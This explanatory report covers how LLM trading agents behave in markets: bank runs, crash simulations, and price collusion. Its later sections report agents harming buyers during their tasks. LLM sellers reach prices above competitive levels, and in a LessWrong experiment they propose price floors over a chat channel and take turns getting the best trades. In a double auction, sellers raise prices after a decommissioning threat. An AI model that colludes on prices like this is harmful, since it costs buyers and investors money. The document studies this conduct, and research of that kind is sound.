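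Depositors also need less confidence to stay than investors did in the ten-investor example. If withdrawals just exceed the limit, the remaining depositors still recover about 0.84 per unit. Withdrawing returns 1 per unit, and staying returns 1.114 if the bank survives. Staying is therefore worthwhile when survival is at least 59% likely, yet most banks failed.

### Small probabilities add up

The way agents report their decisions may explain some of these failures. Each depositor gives a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100, instead of choosing to stay or withdraw, and the program uses that probability to draw the decision at random. Fu and colleagues use probabilities because they show how worried an agent is, not just which choice it favors. The program also relies less on interpreting a written choice correctly.

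But the program repeats the draw every round, so a depositor that reports a 5% chance of withdrawing each time has a 46% chance of leaving at some point in 12 rounds. The bank can therefore fail even if no depositor reacts to the others. If all 15 depositors have equal deposits and report 5% every round, it fails about 20% of the time. If they all report 10%, it fails about 90% of the time.

The depositors cannot account for the repetition because the prompt does not tell them how many rounds there are. An agent that would always stay if it had to choose might still report a 10% chance of withdrawing to express slight doubt.

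Repeated draws are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the baseline, the average reported probability climbed towards 53%, so depositors became more worried as the game went on. The prompt may have contributed, since it repeated in each round that heavy earlier redemptions "may indicate elevated risk". Fu and colleagues suggest that future work test a version in which agents choose directly, which would show how many of the failures come from the random draws.

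### Why early commitments help

Across the games, episodes succeeded more often when agents committed more money early. Episodes in which they committed more than 45% within the first three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues argue that early commitments give the other agents the confidence to stay.

In the bank run, commitments also directly limit how much money depositors can withdraw. Once depositors have committed about 6.5 of the 15 units, or 43%, withdrawing all the remaining money cannot break the bank while those commitments last, provided the bank has not promised any extra payments. With coalitions, depositors committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone, just below that threshold.

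Some evidence suggests that confidence mattered too. Depositors outside the coalitions reported withdrawal probabilities of around 20%, far below the level baseline depositors reached. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor that had not signed an unpaid contract gave a probability of only 5%, citing the 5.6 units that others had committed and the absence of withdrawals. However, locked deposits also reduce the number of withdrawals that the remaining depositors see, so their low probabilities may partly reflect a safer bank.

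Paying for commitments worked less well in bank runs. Promised payments add to a bank's debts and bring it closer to insolvency, and banks used them sparingly. These payments secured an average of 8.9 units, compared with 11.9 for coalitions. In crowdfunding, paid offers produced the highest launch rate but barely sped up launches.

The agreements also change the protocol by adding a separate step before the financial decisions, so agents can learn about new commitments in time to act on them. In the baseline, everything an agent knows about the others is one round old. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment combines earlier access to information with binding contracts, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Showing depositors one another's plans without binding anyone would help separate the two.

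More contact between depositors can also make runs worse. Ruaño and Rajan (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated LLM depositors with different numbers of social connections. Given the same sequence of bad news about the bank, more connections made waves of withdrawals more likely and faster. When two banks shared depositors, distress spread more strongly from one to the other, even if the second bank was healthier. Contact probably has opposite effects in the two studies because coalition members learn that money will stay in the bank, whereas socially connected depositors can pass on the news that others are withdrawing.

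## When do matching sell orders become a crash?

A crash can happen even when no agent expects the others to sell, unlike a run, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to. If many agents read the same bad news and each decides to sell, their orders use up the best bids, and the price falls until enough buyers arrive. How far it falls depends on how fast the shares reach the market compared with how fast buyers come back. The fall can then cause more selling, because some agents treat a lower price or a loss on their holdings as a reason to sell.

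The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how selling can feed on itself without language models. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the official account by two US market regulators, describes a program that set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought at first, then began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, though the same trader had taken more than five hours to sell that much on another occasion. Share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Other factors contributed. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, notes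 that sellers were struggling to find buyers before the large order began. The data firm Nanex also blamed delays in distributing price quotes, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012).

### A market built from measured decisions

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests whether LLM traders could cause or deepen such a crash. The researchers first gave three models 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded how often they bought, sold or held. The situations differed in the recent price change, whether the agent's position was losing money, and whether the prompt included the invented headline about an accounting investigation.

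| Model | Sells after the headline | Reaction to falling prices without a headline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | Sells in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position is losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Buys in up to 67% of cases if it has just bought its shares, sells in up to 33% if they are losing money |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never trades |

The simulated agents then buy and sell with these probabilities. Each starts with 300 shares, and an agent that sells puts its whole position into one order. As a check on the recorded probabilities, in some markets Luna instead made each agent's decision in a live call during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, nine of ten of these markets crashed, the same number as with the recorded probabilities.

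Agents trade one asset worth $100 for an hour, in one-second steps. Value traders trade against them by a fixed rule. Together, the value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. A fall of at least 5% below $100 counts as a flash crash, and a fall of at least 10% counts as a severe one. The main results come from 50 runs of each setting, with up to 800 agents.

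These rules limit how fast anyone can sell without causing a crash. If a trader sells 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders also buy 200 a second, which happens at $2.50 below value. In the simulation, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, lowered the price by a similar 2.6% when no LLM agents were present. A larger program sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. The same calculation gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%.

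Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, at staggered times, and its order appears to reach the market about 240 seconds after the agent reads the news. In one published run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the headline arrives at minute ten. The price stays at $100 for another four minutes, then drops to about $91 and recovers within minutes. By the time the first sale reaches the market, every agent that received the headline has already started a decision based on it. So although the market is asynchronous, agents in this first wave know no more about one another's sales than they would under the simultaneous protocol.

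### How many agents it takes

Without LLM agents, the false headline lowers the price by only 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, a crash goes from rare to certain as their number triples:

| DeepSeek agents | Runs that crash after the headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The rates for the other two models are within eight percentage points of these. With 400 agents, the deepest fall averages about 9.6% for all three models.

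Two hundred DeepSeek agents hold 60,000 shares, half as many as the smaller sell program, which caused no crash. But the agents sell much faster, in about four minutes. Each has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving the headline, so together they sell about 233 shares a second, which should push the price about $2.92 below value.

The rest of the fall probably comes from bunching. Each agent sells 300 shares at once, and by chance several orders arrive within a few seconds. These clusters make the price more volatile, and volatility raises the impact of the next order, up to fivefold. When the researchers removed this link, 200 agents never caused a crash. With 400 agents, every run still crashed, because they sell about 467 shares a second on average, enough to push the price $5.83 below value even if the orders arrive evenly.

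In the market with 400 agents, removing any one agent would not prevent the crash, since 300 agents also crash it every time, but removing the headline would. Similarly, in the linear price model, correcting what all the agents saw changed the price more than cancelling any one order.

Prices also overshoot when the news is true. When the asset's value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. The agents' owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares.

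The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the depth of the market, and the researchers compare their simulated market to a thinly traded stock. They also simulated markets two, five and ten times deeper, increasing the number of agents by the same factor. Crashes occurred in 0% to 24% of runs scaled up from 200 agents, and in 96% to 100% of runs scaled up from 300. The lower figures fit the bunching explanation, because a larger population spreads its orders more evenly over the four minutes.

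### When a falling price brings more sales

In the two sell programs there is no headline, so the agents react only to prices. The models then differ much more. The table gives the average deepest fall:

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Smaller sell program | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
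| Larger sell program | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Luna can start a crash but does not deepen one, because its agents do not respond to price changes. DeepSeek does both, and its agents turn the smaller program into a crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini's agents do some buying when the price dips, but they also sell when they are losing money, and 800 of them turn the smaller program into a crash in 92% of runs.

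These rates are less certain than the headline results because the probabilities for each market situation come from only nine answers. Resampling those answers gave crash rates for the smaller program of 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents. The larger crash deepened more consistently, with falls of 15.8% to 18.1% for 400 DeepSeek agents.

Automatic stop-losses produced the most extreme feedback. When they sold each agent's shares at a 3% loss, the first sales triggered more, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. These sales followed a fixed rule, so the collapse didn't depend on any model's judgment.

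### Spreading the sales over time

The researchers then changed when the agents traded. All settings in the next table used DeepSeek's measured decisions, and most had 30 runs.

| Timing | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Average deepest fall in the larger program, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order every 240 seconds at most (baseline) | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
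| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13% to 17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |

Giving each agent its own cycle made the largest difference after the headline. With 400 agents, the crash rate fell from 100% to 13%, although the agents had the same instructions, shares and reaction to the news. With 600 agents, however, the crash rate was 97%.

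A rough calculation suggests that slower selling accounts for nearly all of this improvement. If each agent's order arrives one full cycle after the agent reads the headline, its sale reaches the market one to two cycles after the news. With cycles of 60 to 600 seconds, sales are spread over 19 minutes instead of four. At their busiest, 400 agents on varied cycles sell about as fast as 123 on the shared cycle, and 600 about as fast as 185. On the shared cycle, crashes occur in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200, so the 13% rate for 400 agents on varied cycles is about what we would expect. The rate for 600 is slightly higher than expected, perhaps because a longer busy period gives orders more chances to bunch.

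When 200 agents each sold in a single order, 87% to 93% of headline runs crashed. Splitting each sale into two orders cut that to 13% to 17%, and splitting it into four eliminated crashes. Smaller orders each move the price less, which matters when a crash depends on orders bunching together. Splitting helps less with 400 agents, because they sell fast enough on average to cause a crash without bunching. Every 400-agent run still crashed, whether agents split their sales into two orders or four.

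Timing also mattered in an earlier simulation without language models. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), the chance that one distressed seller caused a crash depended critically on the seller's share of trading volume and the average time between its orders.

Neither change removed the agents' effect on a crash that began elsewhere. When their decision cycles varied, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall caused by the larger selling program from 9.2% to 13.3%. Faster decisions made the fall much worse. With a 240-second cycle, the agents' sales arrive near the end of the five-minute program, but with a 60-second cycle, they arrive while the program is still selling heavily.

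### Different models and different investors

Mixing the three models did almost nothing to prevent crashes after the headline. The crash rate was 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 400, because all three models usually sell on the news. Mixing helped more when something other than the headline started the crash. In the larger program, the average fall was 12.8% with 400 mixed agents, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because a third of the mixed agents followed Luna and did not sell in response to price.

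Varying the instructions worked better than varying the models. The researchers told each agent to act as a day trader, a cautious retiree, a value investor, a saver who buys and keeps shares, or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. The saver and the value investor held after the headline, which lowered DeepSeek's share of sell decisions from 100% to 67%. The crash rate fell to 4% with 200 agents, about the rate expected with a third fewer sellers, but was still 100% with 400 agents.

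The same mix of investor types made another shock worse. Luna's agents had ignored price changes under the original prompt, but those told to be momentum traders sold when the price fell. With 400 Luna agents, the smaller sell program then caused a crash in every run, up from none under the original prompt. Adding investor types therefore protects a market only if the new types don't sell when the price falls.

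### Would taking turns prevent the crash?

The timing results show that agents can cause a crash by acting on shared news within the same few minutes, even if they don't act in the same second. They don't show what would happen if the agents traded strictly in turn, because every change to the timing also changed how fast shares reached the market. A strictly sequential protocol fixes only the order of moves and what each agent sees.

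Turn-taking alone would do little to restrain agents that sell on the headline at any price. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every headline case, whether the price had recently risen or fallen by 6%, so seeing earlier sales would probably not have stopped them. With 400 agents, about 373 receive the headline and sell 112,000 shares in total. If the simulator processed all these sales before the value traders could respond, the price would fall by about $45 even at its lowest price impact. Under the simulator's price rule, the drop would be the same whether it added the orders together or processed them one by one.

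The length of each turn would matter much more. If one agent sold 300 shares every second, the value traders could keep the price about $3.75 below value, which is not a crash. If two agents sold every second, the gap would be $7.50. A sequential simulator that pauses the market between turns could therefore produce a crash that the same agents, in the same order, would not cause if buyers had time to respond.

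Seeing earlier sales could help or harm when agents react to prices. A Gemini agent that has just bought its shares often buys more after a fall, while a DeepSeek agent with a losing position usually sells after a large one. The deeper falls with 60-second decisions fit the prediction that stop-loss sellers do more damage when they can respond to one another. But the agents in that condition both had more recent prices and sold sooner, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

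A further experiment could separate them by fixing when each order reaches the market and changing only the price in each agent's prompt. One version would show every agent the price from before the shock, and the other would show each agent the price left by the previous sale.

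## Which protocol makes collusion easier?

Runs and crashes usually hurt the agents that take part in them, whereas collusion benefits the sellers at the buyers' expense. But each colluding seller could earn more for a while by charging slightly less than the others. Whether collusion lasts therefore depends on how soon rivals notice a price cut and how they respond, and the market protocol affects both.

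### When a high price is worth keeping

Suppose sellers set prices every round, and a single price cut ends their cooperation for good. A seller earns C per round while everyone charges the high price. If it undercuts the others, it earns D in that round and N in every later round, when all sellers compete. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit received a round later. It is lower if the seller is impatient or if the market might close before the next round.

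Keeping the high price is worth C + δC + δ²C + ..., which equals C / (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D + δN / (1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

For example, two sellers of an identical good might together earn 100 per round, or 50 each, at the monopoly price, which is the price a single owner of both firms would choose. A seller that charges a cent less attracts all the buyers and earns almost 100 that round, but competition then drives both sellers' profits to zero. The threshold is (100 − 50) / (100 − 0) = 1/2, so a seller keeps the high price if it values next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. With four sellers, each earns only 25 and the threshold rises to 3/4.

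Collusion can last when this condition holds, but it may not happen, because competing in every round is also an equilibrium. The condition also doesn't show how sellers that never communicate would reach the high price.

### What changes when sellers price in turn

Under the simultaneous protocol, a seller that undercuts makes a full round of sales before any rival can respond. If rivals find out late and the seller enjoys k rounds of extra sales, the condition becomes

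δ^k ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

For the two sellers above, a second round of undetected sales raises the minimum discount factor from 0.50 to 0.71.

If sellers set prices in turn and buyers arrive after both have posted, the two sellers have different incentives to undercut. When the first seller cuts its price, the second sees the cut and can go a cent lower before anyone buys, so the first gains nothing. The second seller can undercut safely because the first has already committed to its price for the round.

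| Who undercuts | Rounds of extra sales before a rival responds | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Either seller, simultaneous prices published every round | 1 | 0.50 |
| Either seller, simultaneous prices published a round late | 2 | 0.71 |
| First seller, prices set in turn | 0 | 0 |
| Second seller, prices set in turn | 1 | 0.50 |

When sellers take turns, the temptation to undercut falls mainly on the last one to post a price before the buyers arrive. In an order book it is less concentrated, because a buyer may act between two sellers and accept the lower price before any rival can match it.

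Taking turns also makes it less risky to raise a price. A seller that raises its price alone in a simultaneous round loses sales until the others follow. When sellers take turns, the first can raise its price without losing sales if the others follow before the buyers arrive.

### Algorithms that learned to charge more

Much of the early evidence comes from Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that some investors in the fund experiment used. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had Q-learning algorithms set prices simultaneously for similar but not identical products. The algorithms reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Lee (2026) explains in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the algorithms also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

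In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2021), Q-learning sellers set prices in turn and also reached prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites both studies for the view that the stability of such collusion depends on timing and on what sellers can observe. That view agrees with the formula, but comparing two separate studies can't show how much of any difference in their results comes from the order of moves.

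Researchers also disagree about why the algorithms charge high prices. Some studies Lee reviews suggest the algorithms experiment too little, so they may never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Another found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. If the cause is too little experimentation, the sellers aren't deterring one another, and quicker detection would make little difference.

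### Two language models setting prices

Q-learning sellers need long training before they price well, whereas a language model can start pricing immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in the market Calvano and colleagues used. Two agents set prices simultaneously in each of 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit, which didn't mention collusion or reveal how demand depended on price.

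The researchers compared two versions of the prompt in 21 runs each. One told agents to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged them to try aggressive options and reminded them that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the profitability prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. When asked, agents with the profitability prompt also answered that a lower price usually sells more, so the reminder probably changed what the agents focused on.

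A later version of the paper repeats the test with GPT-5.2, using the profitability prompt. These are average results for the last 50 periods, in units where each product costs 1 to make and profits are per seller:

| Sellers | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt plus a preference for earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
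| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting prompt but earned less. Under the demand formula, each seller would have earned about 32.5 if both had always charged 1.79. Their prices must therefore have varied, between the two sellers or across runs, in ways that reduced their earnings.

The third row of results tests the discount factor. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should make collusion harder, but the average price hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because an agent can prefer earlier profit and still value later profit enough to sustain collusion. Under the demand formula, a seller that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price can earn at most about 41.2 in that period,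 so the threshold discount factor for collusion is (41.2 − 33.8) / (41.2 − 22.3) = 0.39. An agent that values next period's profit at 90% of this period's is far above that threshold. A stronger test would give agents an exact discount factor, above 0.39 in some runs and below it in others.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose its price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. Replacing the plan with a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The researchers also deleted the agent's other notes in both cases, but that can't explain the opposite effects.

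This is close to a replacement test, but it changes an agent's reasoning instead of its price and measures only the next decision. It shows that written worries about price wars affect what the agents charge, but not that a price war would follow a price cut.

Retaliation appears mild in the pricing records. With the profitability prompt, if one seller's price was 0.10 lower in a period, the other's next price was about 0.01 lower on average. Because agents also tended to stay near their own last price, a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.02.

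Undercutting would still be profitable against a response that small. Suppose one seller permanently lowers its price from 1.92 to 1.66, and its rival responds only at the average rate. The demand formula gives the first seller an eventual profit of about 39 per period, compared with 33.8 at the monopoly price. Agents may react more strongly to a large cut than to the price changes behind these averages. But a seller that never tries a large cut never learns how its rival would respond, so expecting a strong response could be enough to keep its price high.

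### Four sellers and a high opening price

Lee extended the same market to four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each model. All the models were inexpensive and used little or no step-by-step reasoning. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A seller earns 0.20 per period when all four charge the monopoly price, 0.34 if it alone cuts its price to 1.50, and 0.08 under competition. The threshold is therefore at least (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) = 0.54, higher than with two sellers.

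In the next table, the possible gain is monopoly profit minus competitive profit. The last column shows how often a seller lowered its price right after a rival first undercut it. The figures in that column also include markets with more than one model.

| Four sellers using | Average price | Share of possible gain | Undercuts answered with a cut, after period 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 18% |
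| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 30% |

GPT-5 nano earned less than competitive profits because prices in most of its markets drifted so high that buyers left. Its sellers were neither competing nor colluding successfully.

The two models that earned the most retaliated the least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment kept their prices high. However, the comparison counted even a one-cent price difference as an undercut, and a seller of a distinct product can sensibly ignore a difference that small.

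Opening prices offer another explanation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. The sellers only had to stop cutting prices before they reached the competitive level, without ever having to coordinate an increase. Sellers in all-Claude markets usually did so within 10 to 15 periods. Much of the risk to buyers in this simultaneous market therefore came from the first few rounds.

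In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.03 per period, compared with 0.08 under competition. Under the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to about 1.80 would have earned 0.54 in a single period. Even permanent competition afterwards would have been more profitable than staying at 3.00, so no discount factor could make that price worth keeping. The agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it was a coordination failure that hurt the sellers as well as the buyers.

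Mixing models could strengthen or weaken collusion. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the possible gain, while markets with one seller from each of the four models captured 2%. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which set slightly lower prices. Fish and colleagues found a similar split when one seller had the profitability prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, with the undercutting seller earning more.

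### Sellers that can exchange messages

In those experiments sellers could communicate only through prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can also write to one another. Five buyers each value a lot of metal at $100, and five sellers can each supply one at a cost of $80. In the main comparison, all are GPT-4.1 agents, and each can trade one lot per round for 30 rounds.

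The researchers call this a continuous double auction, but the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks only at the end of each round. Each pair trades at the average of the bid and the ask. The agents therefore move simultaneously, although they can see earlier offers. Sellers receive each other's messages before they choose their next asks.

The experiment had ten sessions with messages and ten without. With messages, sellers asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks became more alike over time. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Yet sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613. The confidence intervals overlap for both price and profit, so neither difference is certain.

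Fewer trades would explain the lower profit. If the profit totals cover all five sellers, dividing them by the average profit per trade gives about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers that held out together for a better price apparently lost more in missed sales than they gained on each trade.

The five buyers and five sellers can all trade without a loss at any price between $80 and $100. Agrawal and colleagues treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but an average of $90.52 is also well within that range, so it doesn't show collusion by itself. The higher asks, their growing similarity and the apparent loss of trades are better evidence that messages changed how sellers behaved.

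The researchers also had the program draw each buyer's opening bid at random from $80 to $85 and each seller's opening ask from $95 to $100. Opening offers had varied widely between sessions and could influence everything that followed, as they also can in a sequential auction without collusion. Restricting them made the two conditions easier to compare, but it also started every session with high asks. Drawing the asks from a lower range in some sessions would show whether messages can raise a low price or only help to maintain a high one.

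High prices also appeared for a reason that does not require coordination. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. The message also said that management was scoring each seller on the average price of its completed trades, so a seller could protect its score by refusing low-priced trades, whatever the other sellers did.

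### A sealed-bid market with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports much more explicit price fixing. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds in a sealed-bid batch auction. Agents could see past trades but not current bids, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. An optional channel let them message traders on either side. The prompts included an instruction to maximize profit but no suggestion to coordinate.

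Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns getting the most favourable trades. In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent assigned asks of 65, 66 and 67 to the three sellers. Sealed bids kept sellers from catching a cheat before the trades happened, but messages let them agree on prices in advance.

The language model o3, which was also one of the models being judged, read the game records and scored them for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These figures come from an informal experiment and measure something different from the prices in the double auction. The post doesn't compare the sellers' prices with a competitive benchmark or with games without chat, or report the number of games behind each percentage.

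Some of the high scores went to agreements between a buyer and a seller. In one case, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. If the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, extreme orders like these make the pair more likely to be matched with each other, still at the price they agreed on. This may shut out other traders, but it is not collusion between sellers to raise prices.

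The prompt may also have made the agents less cautious, because it described them as execution algorithms in a setup where another system handled risk checks. The post is good evidence that many models will propose price fixing when they have a private channel, but poor evidence of how often they succeed. Every game used sealed bids, so the results can't show whether sealed bidding encouraged collusion.

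### Speculators that hold back

Collusion in a financial market can also mean trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $90 is worth $100. Each share they order raises the price by $0.01, and both pay the final price.

| What the speculators do | Shares each | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | $96.67 | $1,111 |
| Both hold back | 250 | $95.00 | $1,250 |
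| One orders more while the other holds back | 375 and 250 | $96.25 | $1,406 for the one that orders more |

The threshold is (1,406 − 1,250) / (1,406 − 1,111) = 0.53. The speculators earn more by holding back, and this leaves the price further from the share's value.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that AI speculators could sustain collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent. The speculators were algorithms that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning), not language models. Yang (2025) describes the market, in slides on the paper, as a repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's model. Informed and uninformed traders in that model submit their orders at the same time, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total, so the protocol is simultaneous.

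Dou and colleagues identify two causes of collusion. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which a speculator treats an unexpected price movement as a sign of cheating and starts trading aggressively. This works when uninformed trading is predictable. In the example, cheating moves the price from $95 to $96.25, which the other speculator would notice in a quiet market but might miss if random orders often moved the price by $2. A sequential protocol that showed the price after each order would make cheating easier to spot.

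The other cause is a learning bias that makes algorithms discard some strategies too readily. It appears to resemble the hot stove effect in the fund experiment, where algorithms stopped investing after a run of bad luck. This bias doesn't depend on detecting cheating, so there is less reason to expect the order of moves to affect it.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which the researchers say is absent. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, but investors who trade at a distorted price lose money with or without one. Language models might behave differently from these algorithms because they have learned about price wars and cartels in training. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer research in which informed AI speculators could coordinate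 to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

### Do the studies rank the protocols?

The evidence doesn't show which protocol makes collusion easier. Learning algorithms reached high prices both when they set them simultaneously and when they took turns. All four experiments with language-model sellers used simultaneous protocols. The auction that Struski and colleagues ran was sequential, but its high-priced trades may not have resulted from collusion.

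A small change to Lee's program would allow a direct comparison. The program could call the four sellers in a random order and show each one the prices already posted in that period. Buyers would choose only after the last seller had posted a price. The researcher could also force one seller to undercut, sometimes when it prices first and sometimes when it prices last, and record how the others respond.

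If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, a seller should be more likely to undercut when it sets its price last. If opening prices matter more, the first seller should have the most influence. A Claude seller that would normally open at 2.50 might go higher after seeing Gemini open at 3.00, while a Gemini seller might go lower after seeing Claude open at 2.50. Taking turns could then raise or lower prices, depending on which model goes first.

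## What do agents trading real money show?

In a simulated market, the experimenter decides when each agent acts. Most real trading venues are asynchronous and execute orders in a queue as they arrive, so they share features of both laboratory protocols. Each order trades at the price the previous one left, as in a strictly sequential market, but agents whose decisions overlap can't see one another's orders, as in a simultaneous market.

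Agents' decisions overlap more when the market is busier, so agents know least about one another's current orders when they trade the most. The real-money accounts that Barton and colleagues recorded made about 300,000 blockchain transactions in 21 days, or about ten a minute across 12 tokens. If a model takes 30 seconds to answer, other agents make about five transactions in that time on average, fewer than one per token, so the market is almost sequential. In the busiest minute of the event, however, agents bought a single token 441 times. An agent deciding then would have missed about 220 of those purchases, which makes the market almost simultaneous.

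These accounts traded with pools instead of an order book. A pool holds two assets, and a formula sets the price from the amounts it holds. In a hypothetical example, a pool contains 100 ether (a cryptocurrency) and 100,000 tokens, and the formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Ten agents see the same price, and each spends one ether. Ignoring fees, the first receives 990 tokens and the tenth 834, and the price rises 21%.

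Each account also had a slippage limit, which cancels a trade if the price has worsened by more than a set percentage. Its range was 0.1% to 50% (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*). If every agent in the example requires at least 90% of the 990 tokens it expected, the first six purchases succeed and the other four fail.

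### Two fleets and the company that ran them

The production record covers two groups of agents:

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | From 8 June 2026, with data to 15 August |
| Accounts | 3,505 | 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly paper accounts starting at $10,000 |
| Market | 12 tokens in pools | About 100 perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid |
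| Decisions | About every five minutes | Every 15 minutes to four hours, or when a condition set by the agent is met |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |

A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price and has no expiry date. The paper-trading accounts used live prices, but their orders never reached the exchange and could not move those prices, so only the first fleet can show how a large group of agents affects its own market.

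All seven authors work for DX Research Group, which built and ran both systems. Their main conclusion is that the software around a model determines its behaviour more than the model's own reasoning does. That conclusion favours a company that builds such software. The company also reports unfavourable results, including the retraction of three of its earlier findings. Outsiders can check the first system's trades on a public blockchain, but the company has released only summary data from the second.

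Neither fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. In the first fleet, 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it at an unchanged price lost about 4.5%. In the second fleet, 15% of the agents active during one week in August made money, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid accounts.

### Crowding into one token

In the rush on 1 March, about 45% of active accounts bought the same token, FEET, within an hour, and the buying was even more concentrated at its peak. The system called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour, so it made at most about 860 calls a minute. If the 441 purchases in the busiest minute came from calls made in that minute, at least half of the decisions in that minute were to buy FEET. Over the whole event, only about 4% of calls led to any transaction.

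Agents also sold in waves. In the largest, they sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. If the average gap was similar, the wave lasted more than an hour, and the system would have called each agent at least a dozen times. The POOPCOIN sellers had time to see earlier sales and react to them, unlike the first wave of agents in the simulated headline crash, who decided before any of their sales reached the market.

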